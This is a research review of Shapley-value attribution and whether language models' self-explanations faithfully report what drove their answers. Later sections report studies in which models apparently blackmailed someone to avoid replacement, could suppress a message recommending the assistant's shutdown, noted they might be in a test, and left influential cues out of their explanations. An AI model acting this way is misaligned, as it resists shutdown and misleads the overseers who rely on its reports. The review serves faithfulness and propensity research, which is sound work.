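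| Model | Average AUROC of its predictions | Agreement, no reason requested | Agreement, reason requested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.637 | 50.0% | 57.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.526 | 45.6% | 47.2% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.614 | 28.9% | 37.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.551 | 25.0% | 29.4% |

Random guessing among three answers would agree 33% of the time. Only Gemma's agreement rate was above 50%. With 47 features per model, the results for Mistral and Qwen are indistinguishable from guessing. Asking for a reason raised every model's average agreement but lowered agreement in four of the twelve combinations of model and data set.

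AlMarri and colleagues suspect that the models based their explanations on words in the feature names, such as "profit" or "liabilities", rather than on how they used the features. The wording of the question may also be a cause, because it asked what impact a feature would have "on the classification task", where the positive class was bankruptcy. A model might call profit "positive" because profit is good for a company, or because it is useful for the task, and still correctly lower its bankruptcy estimate when profit is high. Qwen and Mistral did answer "positive" for the most important bankruptcy feature, although the feature's contribution to their estimates fell as its value rose. It would be clearer to ask whether a higher value raises or lowers the model's estimate of bankruptcy.

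### Why LightGBM cannot settle the question

Both studies also calculated contributions for LightGBM, a decision-tree model trained on the data. In the December study, the average τ between LightGBM's feature ranking and the language models' rankings was 0.04 for bankruptcies, 0.15 for loans and −0.19 for licenses. The contributions had the same sign for 55% to 60% of features.

This does not suggest that the language models' contributions are wrong, because contributions describe the model that produced the predictions. In the October study, LightGBM learned from about 317,000 loans, while the language models had only their general knowledge. If two models use a feature differently, their correct contributions should differ too.

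In that study, a higher interest rate raised LightGBM's estimate of repayment but lowered the estimates of all three language models. Lenders charge risky borrowers more, so a language model may treat a high rate as a sign of risk. LightGBM may already have accounted for that risk through the sub-grade, so the rate would play a different role. LightGBM also relied much more on the sub-grade than on the grade, while Gemma did the reverse. A sub-grade of A1 includes the grade A, so models can get much of the same information from either.

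The comparison is still useful to a lender who wants to know whether a language model weighs features as past loans suggest it should. To check the attribution itself, the lender has to change the features and observe the model's answers.

### Stated reasons and the effects of whole facts

*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) describes an early method, CC-SHAP, that doesn't require interpreting the explanation's text. It calculates how much each part of the input contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two. A score of 1 means full consistency, and average scores in one set of tests ranged from −0.11 to 0.18. But an explanation could be true or false whether or not the model relied on the same input words for it as for the answer.

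In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's explanations cite the whole concepts that affect its answers, such as a patient's vital signs. They had GPT-4o rewrite each question with one concept removed or changed, and measured how much the tested model's distribution of answers shifted. They then correlated these shifts with how often the model's explanations implied that each concept mattered.

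On 30 medical exam questions, the correlation was 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with wide uncertainty. One question described a 19-year-old who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. Removing her mental status on arrival changed Claude's answers more than removing any other concept (0.32 on the study's scale), but Claude never mentioned her mental status in its explanations. It always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07.

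Like left-out effects, these measurements can miss the effect of a fact that overlaps with others, which makes an explanation citing that fact look wrong. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that correlated concepts can make their method fail, and they suggest changing several concepts at once. Shapley attribution does this by varying the background set.

In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (Baig, Gillani and Ali, 2026), twelve models chose among five hotels with randomly assigned ratings, prices and other attributes. The rank correlation between the reasons the models gave and the attributes' measured effects on their choices was 0.59 to 0.85. The models cited brand more than its small effect justified. They did not cite a hotel's position in the list, although being first was worth about $12 a night. Every hotel had a full description, so missing information cannot explain these mismatches.

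### Newer and larger models

The models in the two financial studies were small, with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Larger models did better at a related task in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026), which asked ten models to edit a text just enough to reverse their own classification of it. Each doubling in size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points. Asking a model to name the key evidence first made its edits look more like human reasoning but often made them less successful.

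In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had four models, including GPT-5-mini, choose between options such as two drugs and name the attribute that mattered most. They fitted a logistic regression to earlier choices and used it to calculate each attribute's contribution to the log-odds. These contributions are the regression's exact Shapley values if the options are treated as tied on any absent attribute. The named attribute had the largest contribution 61% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four attributes.

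Some of these mismatches occurred when the top two contributions were nearly tied. The stated attribute differed from the measured one in 42% of cases where the top two contributions were closest and in 11% of cases where they were furthest apart.

*Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of current models. Eleven frontier models answered trivia and common-misconception questions after a user suggested an answer, and ended each response with a line saying what they had relied on. The researchers then asked each question four times without the suggestion. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model had adopted it but gave that answer at most once in those four runs.

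| Model | Credited the suggestion when it was influential | Credited the suggestion when it was not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% |

So newer models' explanations can still leave out what changed their answer. The second column may overstate false credit, since the test detects only a change of answer. A suggestion that raised the probability of an answer from 90% to 99% would probably count as having no influence, even though it would add 2.4 to the log-odds.

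Self-explanations can also be informative. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o on choices that followed randomly generated preferences, such as a liking for low ceilings in apartments. The weights it reported giving to such features correlated at 0.54 with those estimated from its later choices. The correlation was only 0.10 for the original GPT-4o, which had not learned these preferences, so common sense cannot explain the result. Training on examples of accurate reports raised the correlation to 0.74.

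### What a mismatch can mean

The self-explanation may be unfaithful, meaning that it misreports what affected the answer. The hotel and trivia results support this, because neither depends on incomplete descriptions. The hotel study randomly varied the attributes of fully described hotels, and the trivia study removed only the user's suggestion. Zhou and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which models left influential cues out of their written reasoning.

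The attribution could also be at fault, since strange combinations of facts, missingness bias or too few samples may distort it. In the December study, AlMarri and colleagues warn that the contributions they calculated may depend on the typical records and the number of orders. Attributions also depend on the method. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compared SHAP with LIME, which fits a simple model to predictions near one case, on credit risk. The two methods shared eight of their top ten features, but τ was only 0.43 and LIME's first feature was SHAP's eleventh, so a model's self-explanation could not match both rankings.

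Both accounts could also be right, because a model's explanation may describe the complete input, while a Shapley value averages over incomplete versions of it. In Mohammadi's flight question, "$200" has a small Shapley value, but leaving it out of the complete question has a large effect. A model that called the price important would therefore be right about the complete question.

The model may also be explaining an answer it did not choose. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) distinguishes explaining an answer the model chose from justifying one the prompt assigned to it. If a user asked the model to explain PRISM's reconstructed probability for Manchester City, the model would be justifying a number it never gave.

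### Telling the explanations apart

When the attribution and the model's own explanation disagree, the user can start by repeating both. If either varies between runs about as much as the two differ from each other, the mismatch may be noise. Otherwise, the user can change the disputed fact to another realistic value, leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged, and ask for a new estimate in a fresh conversation.

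Freedman and Toni ran a similar test on 314 choices in which the stated and measured attributes differed. Removing the measured attribute changed the model's choice in 59% of cases, while removing the stated one did so in 36%. The measured attribute was therefore the better guide on average, though the stated one often mattered too.

The user should also ask the model to predict the effect of exactly the same change. In the stroke example, removing the patient's age lowers the estimate from 30% to 10%. If the model predicts 12%, it has described the effect well, even if its ranking of the facts differs from the Shapley ranking. If it predicts 28%, its explanation is probably wrong.

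| Result | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- |
| contributions change a lot with other realistic values for absent facts | the attribution depends on its reference values or on unnatural inputs |
| the model predicts the effect in the complete case, but its explanation disagrees with the contributions | the two answer different questions |
| the model repeatedly mispredicts a stable effect in the complete case | the self-explanation is unfaithful |

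The wording of the request for an explanation matters. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026), a study of models that take both images and text, uses prompts with the instruction that "describing an input is not the same as using it". Under these prompts, the model should credit an input only if the answer would have been different without it, and finding no difference is a normal result. This criterion makes the question precise but does not guarantee a correct reply. When Zhou and colleagues added a similar one to their instructions, Qwen3-8B still omitted 96% of influential suggestions. Training the model on its own measured results reduced the omission rate to 14%.

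## What the attributions show about the model's reasoning

Contributions come from the model's answers to a set of prompts, and some conclusions go much further beyond those answers than others. The table lists five conclusions one might draw from age's contribution of 1.53 in the stroke example, ordered from weakest to strongest.

| Conclusion | Does it follow? |
| --- | --- |
| with these prompts, the model's estimate depends on age | yes, if the contribution is larger than the noise |
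| a different age would change the estimate by a similar amount | only as a rough guess |
| the model reached its estimate by reasoning about age | no |
| some part of the network represents age and uses it to calculate the risk | no |
| age causes strokes | no |

The age's nonzero contribution shows, at minimum, that adding the age changed the model's answer for some background set. This follows from the formula, since a contribution is an average of logit differences and can be nonzero only if at least one of those differences is. A contribution of zero would not show that adding the age never changed the answer, because effects in opposite directions can cancel.

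Predicting the effect of a different age is less safe. The 1.53 compares prompts that mention an age of 75 with prompts that mention no age, so it contains no information about 60 or 80. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of how such predictions can go wrong. A model calculates a score of 2 − (x − 1)², where x has mean 0 and variance 1, so the average score is 0. A person with x = 1 scores 2, and the contribution of x is +2. Since x is above average and its contribution is positive, the person might try to raise x further, but the score is highest at x = 1 and falls to 1 at x = 2. It is safer to put the new value in the prompt and run the model again.

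Even if a model forecasts perfectly, its attributions do not show what causes outcomes in the world. "Takes blood pressure tablets" can rightly raise an estimate of stroke risk, because people who take them usually have high blood pressure. But the tablets lower that risk, so a patient who stopped taking them because of the positive attribution would increase their risk of stroke.

### Same contributions, different systems

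Two short proofs show why contributions reveal neither the model's steps nor what happens inside the network.

The Shapley formula uses only the value of each subset of factors. If two systems return the same probability for every subset, they have the same logit differences and therefore the same contributions. A spreadsheet that stored the eight stroke probabilities would get 1.53 for age, 1.02 for hypertension and 0.49 for smoking. A language model that gave the same eight probabilities would get the same contributions, whether it worked through the physiology of strokes or used a published risk calculator it had memorized.

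Models can also reach similar results in different ways. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) describes a method that stops a model's written reasoning at several points and samples continuations to estimate the probability of each final answer. In one illustration, the most likely answer changes from 12 to 18 during the reasoning, which the final answer alone doesn't show.

The other proof concerns systems that do behave differently. Suppose two facts raise the log-odds by these amounts:

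| Facts in the prompt | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0 | 0 |
| only the first | 1 | 0 |
| only the second | 1 | 0 |
| both | 2 | 2 |

In system A, each of the two facts adds 1 to the log-odds in either order. In system B, a fact adds 0 if it comes first and 2 if it comes last, which averages 1. Each fact's contribution is therefore 1 in both systems. But if the starting risk is 5%, one fact alone raises it to 12.5% in system A and leaves it at 5% in system B.

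The Shapley formula loses more information as the number of factors grows. Ten factors have 1,023 non-empty subsets, each with its own change in log-odds, and the formula reduces these to ten numbers. A factor's effect alone and its effect when left out recover some of this information. These two effects are both 1 in system A, but 0 and 2 in system B.

Kumar and colleagues found the same equal split in models that multiply independent inputs with an average of zero. The expected output is zero until every input is known, so the inputs share the result equally, whatever their sizes. For example, inputs of 10 and 0.1 give an output of 1, and each gets 0.5. Kumar and colleagues conclude that Shapley values suit additive models much better than multiplicative ones. Using log-odds addresses part of this objection, because facts that each multiply the odds by a fixed amount are additive on that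 scale. It doesn't help with system B, where the two facts interact.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. For reasonably flexible models, attribution methods that are additive and linear, including SHAP, can be no better than random guessing at some questions about a model's behavior, such as whether a small increase in an input would raise the output. The result shows what can happen, so it doesn't mean attributions are usually uninformative. But it is a reason to query the model directly once the user has a specific question.

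### Correlated facts and proxies

A *proxy* is a fact that carries information about another fact, as a neighborhood does about income. Suppose a language model bases its estimate of loan default only on income, and we divide credit for the estimate between income and neighborhood. The neighborhood gets some credit if the method removes income by leaving it out of the prompt, because the model can then infer income from the neighborhood. It gets none if the method replaces income with a reference value.

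A reader who sees credit assigned to the neighborhood might conclude that the model treats two applicants with the same stated income differently because of where they live, which it doesn't. If the neighborhood gets zero credit, the reader might conclude that it never matters, although it would matter for an applicant who didn't state an income.

Adding a proxy to the list of factors can also change the other factors' contributions. Suppose an output is 1 if facts A and B are both known and 0 otherwise, so each gets 1/2. If the user adds fact C, which gives exactly the same information as B, A gets 2/3 while B and C get 1/6 each. If B is a sensitive fact such as ethnicity and C is a proxy that looks harmless, adding C cuts B's reported influence by two thirds, even though the model hasn't changed. Kumar and colleagues warn that two fairness audits of the same model could disagree for this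 reason.

One proposed remedy is to average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. Hypertension would then always come before blood pressure tablets. In the earlier example where the tablets add no further information, hypertension would get the full 1.10 instead of 0.55. The attributions would no longer satisfy the symmetry property, and the user would have to know which facts cause which.

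### Artificial inputs

Kumar and colleagues call the choice of how to fill in absent facts a catch-22, because avoiding strange combinations requires a model of how the facts are related. They cite Slack and colleagues (2020), who built models that discriminated on real cases but behaved fairly on the artificial ones KernelSHAP uses, so the attributions made the models look fair.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes addressing the artificial inputs through training. It counts an attribution as faithful only if the scores predict the effects of changing the input and the model was trained on similarly altered inputs. Leaving whole facts out of a prompt probably comes closer to meeting the training condition than replacing words with underscores, since most ordinary text omits most facts. A user can test the scores by removing factors, but can rarely check a commercial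 model's training data.

There is also some evidence that the averaging is worth the extra computation. In the audit of decision models, Delaunay found that Shapley rankings of words clearly beat rankings based on removing one word at a time, on all three measures of how well a ranking finds the words that most influence an answer. But replacing words with a mask symbol made the top-ranked words seem less influential, which Delaunay attributes to the unfamiliar symbol.

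A related criticism is that Shapley values are provably the unique fair division only after someone has chosen the factors, the absence rule and the scale. Mohammadi, citing Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), points out that one model and one input can have several sets of Shapley values, depending on how the researcher defines the game.

### Credit for irrelevant facts

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) defines an explanation differently, as a *minimal sufficient set* of inputs. The inputs in such a set guarantee the output whatever the other inputs are, but no longer do so if any one of them is removed. An input is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set.

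One of their examples has four inputs that can each be 0 or 1. For the case (0, 0, 1, 1), the output is 0. Fixing the first two inputs guarantees this output, and so does fixing the second and fourth. No minimal sufficient set contains the third. Averaging absent inputs over 0 and 1 gives these Shapley values:

| Input | Relevant? | Shapley value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| first | yes | −0.125 |
| second | yes | −0.333 |
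| third | no | +0.083 |
| fourth | yes | 0 |

The third input gets credit even though it is irrelevant, because learning that it is 1 raises the average output from 0.375 to 0.5 when nothing else is known. The fourth input is relevant but gets no credit, because learning its value raises the average when only the first input is known and lowers it when only the second is known, and these effects cancel exactly.

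*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) had already found such cases by searching small functions. Huang and Marques-Silva then proved that such cases exist for any number of inputs above two or three. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggests that the problem comes from counting every subset. Any group of players may form in a game, but perhaps some sets of facts should not count when explaining a particular output.

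The best defense of Shapley values is that they measure how the expected output changes as facts become known, whereas minimal sufficient sets identify which facts are enough to determine the output. The proofs also show that misleading cases exist, but not how common they are in real models.

The criticism applies more strongly to decisions than to probabilities. A fact is irrelevant to an estimate of 30% only if the other facts already fix the estimate at exactly 30%. If the decision is to treat everyone whose risk is above 20%, many facts can be irrelevant for a given patient because changing them leaves the risk on the same side of the threshold. A user can test whether a set of facts settles the decision by holding those facts fixed and varying the rest.

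### When the model reasons before answering

If a model writes out its reasoning, a new fact can change that reasoning, which can then change the answer. For example, mentioning hypertension might lead the model to write about kidney damage and therefore raise its estimate. The contribution of hypertension includes this effect, even though kidney damage is not one of the factors.

*Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) shows how closely a model's answer can follow its written reasoning. Models estimated a probability from a record of outcomes, and nearly all of them counted the outcomes in their reasoning and calculated a proportion. When Qwen3.8-27B miscounted and the wrong count implied a different answer from the correct count, its answer matched the wrong count in 179 of 183 reasoning traces.

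*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes a more drastic test, which combined the prompt from one decision with the beginning of the reasoning from another, in which the model had chosen a different action. Across 396 such pairs, the model gave an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the action it had originally chosen after the borrowed reasoning, depending on how much of that reasoning was included. It gave only 0.13 to 0.17 to the action it had originally chosen for the prompt.

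However, some influences never appear in the text. In an example from *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a user asked for an alternate history and described Woodrow Wilson as "the world's first fascist dictator". Qwen3-8B portrayed the real, peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 responses, but 27 of the 30 reasoning traces did not discuss how to portray him. A Shapley calculation might show that the user's description had little effect, but neither that result nor the reasoning would explain why.

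Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, look for such influences by adding a suggestion to the prompt, keeping the response fixed, and measuring how the model's probabilities for each next token change. They then train a small module to reproduce the change by editing the network's internal activations, which helps locate where the suggestion acts. The method works even if the response never mentions the suggestion, but it requires access to the network.

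### Attributing the reasoning itself

Researchers can also ask which parts of the written reasoning, or chain of thought, affected the answer. *Shapley Value Attribution in Chain of Thought*, a 2023 blog post, treats the numbers in a worked math solution as the factors. It replaces subsets of earlier numbers with underscores and measures the change in the log probability of each later number.

As with overlapping facts, Shapley values help here because they give credit to redundant information. If a model goes with the majority of three copies of a number, each copy gets a third of the credit, even though altering one barely changes the result. In one example solution, credit was more spread out for GPT-4 than for two older models. According to the post, the attributions do not necessarily match the flow of information inside the model.

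A commenter on the post objected that players in a game can join in any order, whereas text has a fixed order. A result in *SPRM* (2026) shows what happens if the written order is the only one allowed. There is then just one order to average over, so the credit for step t is

v(steps 1 to t) − v(steps 1 to t − 1)

where v is the value of a partial solution, such as the probability that it leads to a particular answer. *Resampling* estimates this difference. The researcher has the model continue many times from just before a step and many times from just after it, and compares how often each set of continuations ends in that answer.

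*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) samples 50 continuations at each step. If about half of them reach the answer, the standard error is 7 percentage points for each estimate and 10 points for the difference between two estimates, so a small effect from a single step would be hard to detect. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) cites evidence that much of the apparent token-to-token change in such estimates is sampling noise.

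That paper also tests whether a useful partial solution is necessary. It compares continuing from the partial solution with starting again, using the same total computation. A partial solution had value that a fresh start could not reproduce in only 1 of 178 cases. So a step with a large effect may have saved the model some computation without being essential to the answer.

The table compares resampling with other ways to study written reasoning.

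| Method | What the researcher changes | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley values within the text | many selections of its parts | unnatural text, and exact calculation soon becomes too expensive |
| editing a step | one number or sentence | the model may correct the change |
| resampling | the continuation before and after a step | needs many samples |
| attribution within a fixed text | earlier parts, while scoring the same later parts | describes only one piece of reasoning |
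| activation patching | the network's internal activations | needs access to the network |

The 2023 post also changed one number in GPT-4's correct solutions by up to 3 and had the model continue from there. GPT-4 still reached the right answer 68% of the time. It may have treated the wrong number as a typo, as another commenter suggested, so this test can make a step look less important than it was.

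*Thought Branches* (2025) addresses this problem by resampling a sentence repeatedly to see whether its content comes back later in the reasoning. In decision tasks, sentences that researchers inserted by hand had small and unstable effects, while resampling the model's own sentences produced larger and more consistent ones. In the paper's blackmail scenarios, sentences about self-preservation had unusually little effect on the models' decisions, even though the models appeared to blackmail someone to avoid being replaced.

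*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much each part of a single fixed text affects the log probability of every later part. The number of model runs grows linearly with the number of parts, so the method takes much less compute than calculating exact Shapley values.

How much the written reasoning affects the answer depends on the task. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, corrupted one reasoning step and had three older models continue from there. The models tended to ignore the corruption on easy tasks and follow it on hard ones. Steps near the end can also be redundant. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* reports that stopping once a model had settled on an answer shortened its reasoning by up to 55% with negligible loss of performance.

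Deleting reasoning also disrupts its format, which according to *Why2Speak* (2026) changes a model's behavior separately from any effect of the content. This problem is similar to missingness bias. Comparing the original text with neutral filler gives a fairer estimate of the content's effect, which was modest but reliable in that study.

All of these text-based methods measure only behavior. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) compares text editing with activation patching, which replaces activations inside the network and checks whether the answer changes as predicted. For Qwen3-4B, 88.2% of stated steps affected the answer according to text editing, but only 76.9% did according to patching. Text editing was therefore a fairly good guide to what happened inside the network, though it overestimated how many steps affected the answer.

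Applying Shapley values inside the network doesn't automatically close this gap. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) attributes an output to internal features that a sparse autoencoder extracts from the model's activations. The attributions identified features linked to sentiment fairly well when researchers had added the sentiment to a text (AUROC 0.79), but were close to chance when they had deleted it (0.51 to 0.52). Most of the measured links between attributions and actual effects were not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The study covered only one model and one task.

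### A Shapley split across many cases

The same formula can divide an explanation of behavior across thousands of cases. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues used it in *Propensity Inference* (2026) to study why language models act in ways people would disapprove of. In one of their 11 simulated environments, an AI assistant decides which messages a chief executive sees and can suppress one that recommends shutting the assistant down.

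The study varied 12 factors independently. Six are strategic, meaning they affect whether misbehavior would serve the AI's goals. Examples are a threat of replacement and a conflict between the AI's goals and those of humans. The other six include the date and instructions to act independently. The study collected 628,653 samples from 23 models and fitted logistic regressions, which add up the factors' effects in log-odds.

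To compare the two groups, they measured how much each improves the fit of the regression (its log-likelihood) over a version with no factors. Let A be the improvement from the strategic factors alone, B from the non-strategic factors alone, and C from all 12. They report

strategic share = (A − B + C) / 2C

This is a Shapley value for a game with two players. The strategic group adds A if it comes first and C − B if it comes second, and the average of the two is (A + C − B) / 2. Dividing that average by C gives the group's share. If A were 60, B 50 and C 100, the strategic share would be 55%.

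For the 17 models with enough data, the strategic share averaged slightly over half, and most models were between 30% and 70%. More capable models did not have consistently higher or lower shares. The factors varied independently by design, so one could not serve as a proxy for another, as facts about real patients often do.

The share measures how well groups of factors predict behavior across these environments, so it can't explain why a model suppressed one particular message. It also depends on which factors the researchers chose and how strongly they worded them. Whether misbehavior would succeed had only a small effect, which could mean the models' reasoning took little account of consequences. But Järviniemi and colleagues note that their prompts conveyed this factor more subtly than threats or goal conflicts.

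The researchers had also adjusted the environments until misbehavior occurred, because they typically saw none at first. Some models wrote that they might be in a test. The newest models in the study, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, are about a year old.

Even when a strategic factor has a strong effect, the model's motive remains uncertain. Goal conflict had an especially large effect on the Claude 4.5 models in an environment where a user asks the assistant to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips. These models almost always sent the email when there was no conflict, but often asked the user for clarification when there was. Asking for clarification counted as unsanctioned behavior, but Järviniemi and colleagues think it could be ordinary caution about a sensitive request.
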